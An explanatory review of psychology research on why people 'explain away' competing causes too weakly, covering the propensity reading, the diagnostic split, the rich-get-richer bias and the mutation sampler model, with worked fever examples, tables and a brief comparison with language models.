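Suppose a virus causes inflammation in 80% of infected people, and inflammation always causes both a fever and aches. If nothing else causes either symptom, 80% of infected patients have a fever, but every infected patient with aches has one. A doctor would be right to use the aches to predict the fever, even though a researcher whose causal network included only the virus and its two symptoms would record a Markov violation.

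This is good evidence that people reason with richer networks than the ones experimenters draw, but it doesn't directly justify weak explaining away. If the virus and the bacterium both cause fever through inflammation, then inflammation is a common effect of the two. The infections remain unrelated until there is evidence of inflammation, such as a fever. As long as the four fever rates are the same, finding the bacterium should lower the probability of the virus as much as before. To justify a smaller drop, people would have to add something that makes the infections tend to occur together, and Park and Sloman's results for one cause with two effects don't show that they do.

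### Probability as a fixed tendency

When someone warns you that a glass bowl will probably break if dropped, you take this as a claim about the bowl. *Moral encroachment and group-to-individual inferences* points out that the warning would be false if the bowl turned out to be made of specially hardened glass. But when a researcher reports that a new drug is likely to be effective, she means that there is strong evidence that it is effective, and her report isn't false just because the drug turns out not to work.

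Explaining away depends on interpreting probability as the researcher does. Tešić, Liefgreen and Lagnado (2020), in *The propensity interpretation of probability and diagnostic split in explaining away*, proposed that some people instead think of a probability as a propensity, the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Suppose a coin has a one-in-five tendency to land heads, and heads turns on a light bulb. Landing heads changes the bulb's tendency to light up. But seeing the bulb lit doesn't change the tendency the coin had when someone tossed it, and neither does learning how a second coin landed.

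The philosopher Paul Humphreys used this asymmetry to argue that propensities can't be probabilities in the ordinary mathematical sense. *Potentiality realism* presents his result as a theorem that propensities can't both measure causal connections and obey all the axioms of probability, including those that lead to Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule gives a probability for a cause given its effect, but the effect has no causal influence on the cause.

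In the fever example, a doctor who thought this way would say that the virus has a one-in-ten tendency to infect people. Her answer would stay at .10 after she learned of the fever and after either result of the bacterium test. She would be right about the tendency, but her answer wouldn't help her decide how to treat this patient.

### Dividing belief between the known causes

Tešić and colleagues also proposed that some people use a shortcut called the diagnostic split when they learn that an effect has occurred. Suppose a bulb lights up only if at least one of two coins lands heads, and someone sees that it is lit. This person reasons that one of the two coins must have landed heads, so each has a .50 probability of having done so. If one coin was twice as likely as the other to land heads, the person might instead assign probabilities of .67 and .33.

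The mistake is to forget that both coins may have landed heads. Because of that possibility, the correct probabilities for two fair coins (.67 each) add up to more than 1. Unlike the propensity reading, this is an error in answering the intended question, but the error is small when the causes are rare and seldom occur together.

Tešić calculates how far each pattern departs from the correct answer when the causes have equal priors, always produce the effect, and are the only things that can produce it. Dividing belief equally comes within 10 percentage points of the correct answer for priors below about .33, and keeping the prior does so for priors above about .63. One or the other therefore gives a reasonable answer to this question for about two-thirds of possible priors.

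In the fever example, a doctor who divided her belief equally between the two infections would raise the probability of the virus to .50, when it should be .35. (If she counted "something else" as a third possibility, she would say .33, which happens to be nearly right.) Her next step should depend on why she divided it. If she thought that exactly one infection was present, finding the bacterium would rule out the virus. She might instead go back to the prior.

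| How the doctor reasons | Fever | Fever and bacterium | Fever, no bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reading | .35 | .12 | .48 |
| Fixed tendency | .10 | .10 | .10 |
| Divides belief, thinks only one infection is present | .50 | 0 | 1 |
| Divides belief, then returns to the prior | .50 | .10 | 1 |

A doctor who thought of the virus as a fixed tendency wouldn't explain away at all. But one who divided her belief would explain away too much, with a drop of 40 or 50 points instead of 23. The diagnostic split therefore makes explaining away too weak only when .50 is lower than the correct probability after the effect, as it is for the two coins.

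### How many people gave each pattern?

Tešić and colleagues tested both ideas with 453 people and three stories. One was about two coins and a bulb. In another, either of two balls drawn from containers completed an electric circuit if it was copper. In the third, Helen drank wine at a dinner party only if Michael or Tom brought some. The two causes in each story had equal priors of .2, .5 or .7, depending on the group.

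Tešić expected people to think of a tendency most often with the coins, because a tossed coin is a physical device with its own tendency. A drawn ball is already copper or rubber, so any tendency belongs to the act of drawing it. In the party story, the probabilities were only the host's estimates.

He based the main comparisons on the 386 people who repeated the priors correctly. Of these, 61% with the coins, 50% with the balls and 45% with the party kept the prior both when they learned of the effect and when they learned of the other cause. Only the difference between the coins and the party was statistically significant. Liefgreen and Tešić then ran a similar experiment with 263 people, in which one cause had a prior of .2 and the other .1. The order was the same, with 40%, 27% and 12.5% keeping the priors, and again only the coins and the party differed significantly.

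This difference between stories is the best evidence for the propensity reading. Keeping the prior isn't strong evidence by itself, since people who can't work out a new figure might also keep it. In Liefgreen and colleagues' earlier coin study, people who kept the priors usually explained that the experimenters had already established the probability, so it shouldn't change. They may have been describing a tendency, or they may have thought the question was about a number in the instructions.

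When the priors are .5, keeping the prior and dividing belief equally both give .50, so we can't tell from the answers which a person was doing. The table therefore shows the group with .5 priors separately. The percentages are calculated from Tešić's totals and include only people who repeated the priors correctly.

| Causes and priors | People | Kept the prior | Divided belief | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
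| Two causes, both .2 or both .7 | 245 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Two causes, both .5 | 141 | 72% | 79% (includes all who kept the prior) | 21% |
| Two causes, .2 and .1 | 208 | 27% | 47% | 25% |
| Three causes, all .2 or all .5 | 100 | 66% | 18% | 16% |

People were much more likely to divide their belief between the two causes when this meant raising their belief in each. Half did so when both priors were .2, compared with 14% when both were .7, where it would have meant lowering their belief in a cause after seeing its effect. When the priors were .2 and .1, about three in five of the people who divided their belief gave each cause .50, and the rest gave .67 and .33.

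An answer of .50 can also mean "I don't know". Tešić and colleagues tested this on another 119 people, using three causes, so that someone dividing belief equally should say .33. Of those with priors of .2 who repeated them correctly, 34% gave this answer for all three causes, so at least some people were dividing their belief. Only 4% did so with priors of .5, where answering .33 would have meant lowering their belief. Tešić concluded that the diagnostic split applies only when it moves belief in the right direction. This fits the data, but he added the restriction after seeing the first experiment's results.

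The shortcut may also affect people who learn from cases. Tešić points out that .50 was the most common answer when Rottman and Hastie's participants judged the probability of a cause from its effect, whether the priors were .5 or .25. The result for .25 is more informative, since participants who kept the prior would have answered .25.

### How much of the weakness do these patterns explain?

In the experiment with 453 people, the two patterns together covered 78% of the wrong numerical answers about a cause given its effect. Tešić counted any answer more than 2 points off as wrong. With priors of .2, someone who divides their belief equally says .50 on seeing the effect, 6 points below the correct answer of .56. If they return to .20 on learning of the other cause, their belief drops by 30 points instead of the correct 36. Someone who keeps the prior doesn't lower their belief at all. So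 although many people divided their belief, those who kept the prior contributed far more to the shortfall in the drop.

They also got the final probability right. Each cause always produced the effect, so the correct answer was now the prior again, which these people had been giving all along. Of the correct numerical answers to this question, 70% came from them. An experimenter who looked only at these answers would think people explained away quite well.

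The size of the shortfall also depends on which answers we compare. Suppose someone with priors of .2 gives one cause a probability of .20 after seeing the effect, .20 if the other cause is also present, and 1 if the other cause is absent. Her answer doesn't drop when the other cause is present, but the gap between her last two answers is 80 points, which is correct. The median gap was correct in all three of Tešić's groups, although the answers as a whole still fell short with priors of .2 and .5.

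This makes it hard to use the propensity reading to explain other experiments, most of which found that the gap itself was too small. A tendency doesn't change when the other cause is absent either, so people who consistently thought this way would show no gap. But Tešić's participants mostly didn't do this. Given how many people answered correctly when told that the other cause was absent, at least 68 of the 200 who had kept the prior until then must have switched to 100%. Tešić treats the 100% answer as simple logic and doesn't apply the propensity reading to it.

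Reading a probability as a fixed tendency also makes less sense when people learn from cases, because nobody tells them what the tendency is. Tešić himself expects this reading to be less common there. Rottman and Hastie's students with priors of .5 raised their estimates when they learned of the effect, and raised them again when they learned that the other cause was present. Students who assumed a fixed tendency or divided their belief equally would not have raised their estimates the second time.

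The questions may have encouraged people to keep the prior. Tešić asked everyone about the priors first and reminded them of their answer when he asked whether the probability had changed, so people may have felt they should defend their original number. But he asked whether the probability that a coin "landed Heads" changed "after you find out" that the bulb was on. That wording refers to what someone has learned about a toss that has already happened, so it fits the standard reading better than a question about how the coin tends to land.

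### Is the change too small to matter?

Someone who answers "the same" may have noticed that her belief should change but thought the change was too small to mention, as Cruz and colleagues suggested about the mosquito answers. If she would describe both 74% and 70% as "about 70%", it seems harsh to say she can't reason about causes.

Tešić's results offer some support. Learning that the effect had occurred should have raised belief in each cause by 36 percentage points with priors of .2, by 17 with priors of .5 and by 7 with priors of .7. With priors of .2, 45% of people correctly said that both causes had become more likely, compared with 17% at .5 and 12% at .7. Then learning that one cause was present should have lowered belief in the other by the same amounts. 36% of people said that it fell with priors of .2, 22% with priors of .5 and 20% with priors of .7.

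However, the diagnostic split could produce much of the pattern for the rise. Dividing belief equally between the two causes raises a prior of .2, leaves a prior of .5 unchanged and lowers a prior of .7. People who did this would have given more correct answers when priors were low, even if they ignored the size of the change.

People also make errors when the correct change is large, so small changes can't explain all of the errors. In Liefgreen and Tešić's experiment, belief in the likelier cause should have dropped by 51 points, from .71 to .20. Only 35% of participants said that it fell, about the same share as when the correct drop was 36 points. Rottman and Hastie's students with priors of .5 showed almost no gap when the correct gap was 40 points.

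### The same questions put to language models

Dettki and colleagues gave language models nearly the same questions as the 48 students. In the 2025 study, the prompt asked how likely a cause was "given the observations". GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro didn't explain away. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) found that 27 of 30 models explained away, 24 of them more strongly than people. Most of the more than 20 models in the 2026 study did too.

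The students' gap is almost certainly about .09. Dettki gives it as both 0 and .09, but describes the students' explaining away as weak rather than absent. The 2026 study used the same students and the same subtraction, and reports a gap of about .1.

Most models treated the observations as evidence about the cause, which suggests that the wording supports the standard reading and counts slightly against the idea that the question is naturally read as being about a fixed tendency. But the models' answers can't show how the students understood the question. The models may have been trained on worked examples of explaining away, and they relied more on background knowledge of economics, weather and society. The students also answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have kept their answers near the middle.

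The comparison also doesn't show that the students were wrong. Nobody told them or the models the priors or the strengths of the causes, so the questions had no single correct answer. The models that explained away strongly and treated the causes as unrelated answered as if each cause had a power of at least .75 and the leak was at most .1. The students seem to have given more weight to unmentioned causes, and someone who does that should explain away less.

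## What mental process would produce weak explaining away?

We had to count patients in four groups to work out how far the probability of the virus should fall. People presumably do something simpler, and psychologists have proposed several ideas about what that is. A good account should also explain Markov violations, because experiments that find weak explaining away usually find those too.

### The rich get richer

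Perhaps people judge each variable to be more likely when more of the other variables are present. Rehder called this an associative bias in 2014, Rottman and Hastie called it a monotonicity assumption, and Rehder and Waldmann called it the rich-get-richer principle. Derringer and Rottman argue that these are essentially the same idea, which they call cue consistency.

The principle produces Markov violations in a common-cause structure. In the earlier example, once a test has confirmed the virus, a cough provides no further information about a fever. But someone following the principle would think a fever more likely if there is also a cough, because two of the other variables are then present instead of one.

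In a collider, the same tendency works against explaining away. When a feverish patient turns out to have the bacterium, correct reasoning lowers the probability of the virus, but the principle raises it because the fever and the bacterium are both present. Rehder and Waldmann thought people's answers reflect both influences. Belief in the virus falls too little if correct reasoning is the stronger influence, and rises if the principle is stronger.

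A variable is "present" here when it has the value named in the causal link. If low interest rates cause high retirement savings, then low rates count as present. Experimenters vary which values they link, so people can't be making the mistake just by matching "high" with "high". People also make the mistake without a description of the links. Derringer and Rottman's participants had none, so any sense of what was consistent must have come from the microbes they had seen.

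In *Beyond Markov*, Rehder (2016) expressed a version of this idea mathematically. He multiplied the probabilities of two states, all variables present and all variables absent, by the same number, k, and then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. Given that the effect has occurred, the odds ratio between the causes is then k times what it should be.

In one of Rehder's illustrations, k is about 2.1. Applied to the fever example, this raises the odds ratio among feverish patients from .14 to .30, so the infections still explain each other away, but less. When nobody knows whether the patient has a fever, the odds ratio rises from 1 to 4.2, so two unrelated infections seem to go together. Explaining away disappears only when k reaches 7. Someone with a k of 7 who didn't know whether the patient had a fever would give the virus a probability of .43 if the patient had the bacterium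 and less than .02 otherwise.

Rehder compared this model with one in which information leaks along the arrows, past variables that should block it. If information leaks, the error should shrink as the distance between two variables grows, whereas distance should matter much less if people expect all the variables in the network to be present or absent together.

He tested this with 96 students and networks of five variables. In one network, a cause had two effects, and each had an effect of its own. Students who knew that the cause was present rated one of its direct effects about 15 points more likely when the other was present. The error was about the same size for the two outermost variables, even when students knew that all three variables between them were present. This counts strongly against the leaking model.

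Other students learned the same network with its arrows reversed, so that it was a collider. They rated one direct cause about 10 points more likely when the other was present and the effect was unknown. When the effect was present, their explaining away was slight and not statistically significant. Rehder's preferred model was also wrong here, because it predicted weaker explaining away between the outermost causes than between the direct ones, and the students showed no such difference.

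Some of the experiments in earlier sections are harder to reconcile with the rich-get-richer principle. Rottman and Hastie's students with priors of .5 failed to explain away, but they judged the causes independent, so they made only one of the two errors that the principle should produce. If belief rises with the number of variables present, their estimate for a cause whose rival was unknown should have fallen between their estimates for a present and an absent rival, but it was the lowest of the three.

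The London students and many participants in the mosquito experiment made the opposite mistake. Even with no known effect to explain, they lowered their belief in one cause when they learned of another. The principle predicts that they would raise it, so a tendency to see variables as going together didn't cause this mistake. The form of the question can't fully explain it either, because Hall's participants did the same when they rated probabilities.

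### Shortcuts for uncertain causes

Fernbach and Rehder (2013), in *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, looked for steps of the calculation that people might skip. An alternative cause takes the most effort to account for when nobody knows whether it is present, because a person must then multiply its strength by its probability. They could save effort by assuming it is definitely present, definitely absent, or always effective.

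In their experiments, students learned about invented categories such as Myastars, a type of star in which high density causes a large number of planets. The students could see a diagram of the causes and their strengths throughout, so they didn't need to remember them.

In the first experiment, 96 students learned that, even without high density, other features gave a star many planets in either 25% or 75% of cases. The strength of these alternative causes made no difference when students predicted planets from density. If density has a power of 40%, the correct probability of many planets is 55% with the weak alternatives and 85% with the strong ones. Students did take the alternatives into account when they reasoned from planets to density. They rated high density at 15.1 on a 20-point scale when the alternatives were weak and 13.9 when they were strong.

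In the second experiment, the alternative was a single named feature, such as a very hot temperature, and students did not learn whether the star had it. The strength of the alternative made no reliable difference.

In the third experiment's test of explaining away, 48 students judged how likely a cause was when the effect was present and the alternative cause was absent, present or explicitly unknown. Their average rating was 14.9 when the alternative was absent and 12.8 when it was present. When the alternative was unknown, the rating was reliably lower than when it was absent and no different from when it was present.

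For their predictions, Fernbach and Rehder assumed that each cause was present in 67% of cases and that nothing else produced the effect. The correct ratings would then average about 20 with the alternative absent, 16.5 with it unknown and 15.6 with it present. The students' ratings differed by 2.1 between "absent" and "present", about half of the correct 4.4. The lack of a drop between "unknown" and "present" means little, since the correct drop was less than one point. The students weren't told the priors, though, so these figures are only a rough guide.

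Fernbach and Rehder concluded that people tend to neglect alternative causes when they are uncertain about them and do much better when they know whether those causes are present. This is well supported for predictions but helps less with explaining away. Someone who assumed that an unknown alternative was absent would be certain of the first cause as soon as the effect occurred, and would then lower their belief too much on learning that the alternative was present. The students' judgments about causes looked more as if they had assumed the alternative was present. But their predictions of the effect were almost as low when the alternative was unknown as when it was absent, so they don't seem to have made the same assumption for both kinds of judgment.

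The shortcuts also apply only when people don't know whether the rival cause is present. In most of the experiments with numbers, people knew whether it was present when they gave each of the two answers being compared, and the gap between those answers was too small. Something other than the shortcuts must have reduced that gap.

### Thinking of a few cases

In *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, Davis and Rehder (2020) proposed that people answer causal questions by imagining a short series of concrete cases. They called their model the mutation sampler because each case differs from the previous one by at most one change. The model uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities that are hard to calculate directly.

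In the fever example, a case is a patient who has or lacks each of the virus, the bacterium and a fever, so there are eight possible states. A person begins with either a patient who has all three or a patient who has none. Suppose she begins with all three, which 96 of our 10,000 patients have.

She then picks one variable at random and considers changing it. If the change leads to a more common state, she accepts it. Removing the virus leads to a patient with only the bacterium and a fever. That state is more common, with 738 patients, so she moves to it.

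If a change leads to a rarer state, she accepts it with a probability equal to the new state's frequency divided by the current state's. Suppose she next considers removing the fever. Only 162 patients have only the bacterium and no fever, so she accepts this change with probability 162/738, or .22. If she rejects it, she counts the current state again and considers another change.

After some number of steps she stops and answers from the states she has visited. To judge the probability of the virus in a patient with a fever and the bacterium, she calculates the share of visited states with both that also include the virus. If she visited no state with both, she answers 50%.

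After very many steps, the share of time she spends in each state approaches its true probability, and her answers are correct. If she takes only a dozen or so, her starting point still matters, so she has spent too much time in or near the states where everything is present or everything is absent.

A calculation simpler than the sampler itself shows how such a bias would affect explaining away. Suppose a person's imagined population contains 9,000 patients in the usual proportions, 500 extra patients with both infections and a fever, and 500 extra patients with neither infection and no fever. Each of these two starting states then has an extra weight of 5%.

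Among the imagined patients with a fever, 587 have both infections, 664 have only the virus, 664 have only the bacterium and 729 have neither. Without the extra 500 patients, the first group would number only 87. The probability of the virus is now .47 if the bacterium is present, .47 if it is unknown and .48 if it is absent, so explaining away has almost vanished. If the person doesn't know about the fever, the virus has a probability of .42 with the bacterium and .09 without it, as if the infections tended to occur together.

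The last column of the table shows what the sampler would do if many people each counted 12 states, including the first, and half of them began at each starting state. We pool all the states they visit.

| What the person knows | Correct probability of the virus | With 5% extra weight | From chains of 12 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, bacterium present | .12 | .47 | .39 |
| Fever, bacterium unknown | .35 | .47 | .47 |
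| Fever, bacterium absent | .48 | .48 | .55 |
| Fever unknown, bacterium present | .10 | .42 | .36 |
| Fever unknown, bacterium absent | .10 | .09 | .17 |

With short chains, the gap between the first and third rows is 15 points instead of 36. People who reasoned this way would explain away in the right direction but too weakly, and they would treat the infections as related when they didn't know about the fever.

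Starting with everything present is odd in this example, because that state is the second rarest of the eight. Davis and Rehder think people choose their starting states after a quick look at the causal links, ignoring how strong they are and even which way the arrows point. According to Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, this habit is generally good. When people can imagine only a few cases, starting with states that seem likely makes their answers more accurate in a wide variety of networks, although it also causes Markov violations.

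Davis and Rehder's sampler is more specific than the rich-get-richer principle, so it is easier to prove wrong. In Rottman and Hastie's experiment with priors of .5, the effect never occurred without one of the causes, and the sampler can never move to a state with a probability of zero. Suppose students used the sampler when they knew that the effect was present and one cause was absent. Those who visited any relevant states would find the other cause in all of them and answer 100%. Those who visited none would answer 50%. The students' average answer was 69%, so about three-fifths of them would have had to answer 50%, unless they doubted the experimenters' statement that nothing else mattered.

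### Does more time help?

If people explain away weakly because they stop too soon, they should do worse when they have to hurry. Ivar Kolvoort and four co-authors tested this in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*. Participants had 6, 9 or 20 seconds to answer each question about a collider, a common-cause structure and a chain. Unlike many tests of the sampler, these experiments measured explaining away itself.

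The collider had the same priors and powers as in Rottman and Hastie's experiment with priors of .5. In the first experiment, participants should have lowered their estimate by 11 points when they learned that the rival cause was present, but they raised it by 5. When they learned that the rival cause was absent, they should have raised their estimate by 29 points, but they raised it by less than one.

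These were the more accurate participants. The researchers had excluded 15 of the original 41 because their answers were off by more than 18 points on average, and someone who answered 50% to every question would be off by 18.

Shorter deadlines made the answers less accurate overall. The average error was 14.5 points when people had 6 seconds to answer and 12.6 when they had 20. But the deadlines had no detectable effect on explaining away, and the data were 11 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. Markov violations didn't change either. A second experiment, with 17 participants left after 20 were excluded, gave the same results.

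People made more errors under time pressure because their answers moved closer to 50%. In the second experiment, people were less confident in answers that had moved toward 50%, but their confidence was unrelated to how well they explained away. Kolvoort and his co-authors concluded that caution about extreme answers and failures to explain away have different causes.

This is a serious problem for the sampler. It could still fit the results if people stop after a fixed number of cases, few enough to imagine in 6 seconds, even when they have more time. But that would give up one of the model's clearest predictions. The model also predicts that people with less time will more often fail to visit a relevant state and fall back on 50%, but answers near 50% were no more common with shorter deadlines.

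The rich-get-richer principle fares somewhat better in these experiments. Biases of this kind usually grow under time pressure, and this one didn't. But counting how many variables are present is so easy that 6 seconds may be enough, and people who think longer may have no reason to doubt the result.

### Why the same person gives different answers

Someone who imagines a few random cases should give a different answer if asked the same question again. People's answers to causal questions vary a lot, but until recently most experimenters asked each person a question only once, so the variation could have come from differences between people.

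Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, disguised the repetition by using five subject areas, swapping the two effects, and asking sometimes for the probability that a variable was present and sometimes for the probability that it was absent. Each person gave 20 answers to each of six types of question. Two answers from the same person to the same type of question differed by about 11 to 14 points on average.

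They compared several explanations for weak explaining away. People might reason correctly but respond imprecisely, misread the question, or be unsure how strong the causes are. The other candidates included a revised version of the sampler from *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments* (Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen, 2023).

In the original sampler, people answer with the share they find among the relevant cases. If they imagined three relevant patients and all three had the virus, they would say 100%. Real participants rarely give such extreme answers. In the Bayesian version, people combine the imagined cases with a prior expectation about the answer. If x of n relevant cases have the feature, the answer is

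(x + β) / (n + 2β)

where β is the strength of the prior expectation. With β at 1, three out of three gives 80% instead of 100%, and one out of one gives 67%. With no relevant cases, the answer is 50%, as before. This version could therefore explain Rottman and Hastie's average of 69%, which the original has trouble with. It also narrows the gap between any two answers, including the gap that measures explaining away.

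The Bayesian sampler was the best model for 17 of the 29 participants. For another 8, the best model was correct reasoning followed by an imprecise response, usually combined with some guessing. None of the models fully reproduced how variability differed between types of question. For example, answers varied less when people knew the state of only one other variable than when they knew two, but the sampler predicted no such difference.

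Kolvoort and colleagues used only a common-cause structure. Their results support the idea that many people imagine a small number of cases, but the researchers didn't test whether this is why people explain away too weakly.

### Causes that prevent their effects

Inhibitory causes provide a sharper test of which states people start from. Suppose a virus causes fever and prevents hunger. Both links hold in a patient who has the virus and a fever but isn't hungry, and in a patient who has neither but is hungry. If people start from these states, they should judge that a patient with a fever is less likely to be hungry, even when they know the patient has the virus. Earlier experiments used causes that promoted their effects and found the opposite error, in which people treated the two effects as going together.

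Rehder (2024), in *Extending a Rational Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, found this reversal in common-cause structures, chains and colliders whenever one link was inhibitory and the other wasn't. When both links were inhibitory, the error returned to its usual direction. The sampler predicts this too, since two effects that the same cause prevents should be present or absent together. A simple rule that a variable is likelier when more of the others are present can't explain the reversal unless it also takes account of whether each link promotes or prevents its effect.

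Rehder's third experiment used colliders, so it tested explaining away directly. When both causes promoted the effect, participants explained away, but much less than a causal network fitted to their answers predicted. The sampler fitted the answers better than the network did, even after a penalty for its extra parameter, the number of steps. The sampler did worse only when Rehder assumed very strong causes and very few steps, which made it predict far more extreme answers than people gave.

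These comparisons depend partly on how the causes are assumed to combine. Rehder used a logistic rule, in which each cause adds to or subtracts from a total that is then converted into a probability. Models based on rules like the noisy-OR fitted most participants less well, even with an extra parameter. The choice of rule affects how much explaining away counts as correct, although two promoting causes explain each other away under either rule.

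The sampler should also weaken Kelley's augmentation, in which an obstacle raises belief in the other cause. In the earlier job example, 70% of successful healthy applicants are highly skilled, compared with 83% of successful applicants who had a cold. The states that fit the links are a skilled, healthy applicant who gets the job and an unskilled applicant with a cold who doesn't. With 5% extra weight on each, the figure for healthy applicants rises to 75% and the figure for those with a cold stays at 83%, so the cold raises belief in skill less than it should.

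### When no state fits

If Markov violations come from starting at states that fit all the causal links, they should disappear when no such states exist. Rehder tested this in 2025 with 112 students and a network of four variables, in which one cause had two effects, each of which influenced a final effect. In one set of materials, low interest rates led to small trade deficits and high retirement savings, both of which influenced job mobility.

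For half of the students, all four links promoted their effects, so the states with everything present or everything absent fitted every link. For the others, one of the two links to the final effect was inhibitory. For instance, high retirement savings prevented high job mobility, because workers who felt secure had less reason to look for better-paid jobs. The first cause then made the final effect more likely by one route and less likely by the other, so no state fitted all four links. Rehder predicted that these students would have no preferred starting point.

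All the students judged how likely one of the two middle variables was, knowing the first cause and sometimes the other middle variable. The other middle variable should not have affected their judgments. With four promoting links, students rated a middle variable 9.6 points more likely when the other was present. The difference was 2.5 points when one link was inhibitory, and it wasn't statistically significant.

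This result is good evidence for the sampler, because the students could have ignored the altered link when answering. But an associative account could also predict it, if people keep track of which links promote and which prevent. The two middle variables would seem to go together because they share a cause, and to oppose each other because they influence the final effect in opposite directions. If these two associations were about equally strong, they would cancel out.

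The model fits are also inconclusive. In the groups with an inhibitory link, the sampler with a random starting point fitted only marginally better than the sampler with the usual starting points, and correct reasoning fitted slightly better than both. Rehder expected correct reasoning to fit best in these groups, because a sampler with no preferred starting point only approximates it.

The experiment didn't isolate explaining away, because each question gave the state of at most two variables. To isolate it, students would have to judge one middle variable while knowing the states of the first cause, the other middle variable and the final effect. With four promoting links, the sampler predicts that they would explain away too weakly. With one inhibitory link, learning that one middle variable is present should instead make the other more likely once the final effect has occurred. In that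 case, the sampler predicts that students with no preferred starting point would change their belief by about the right amount.
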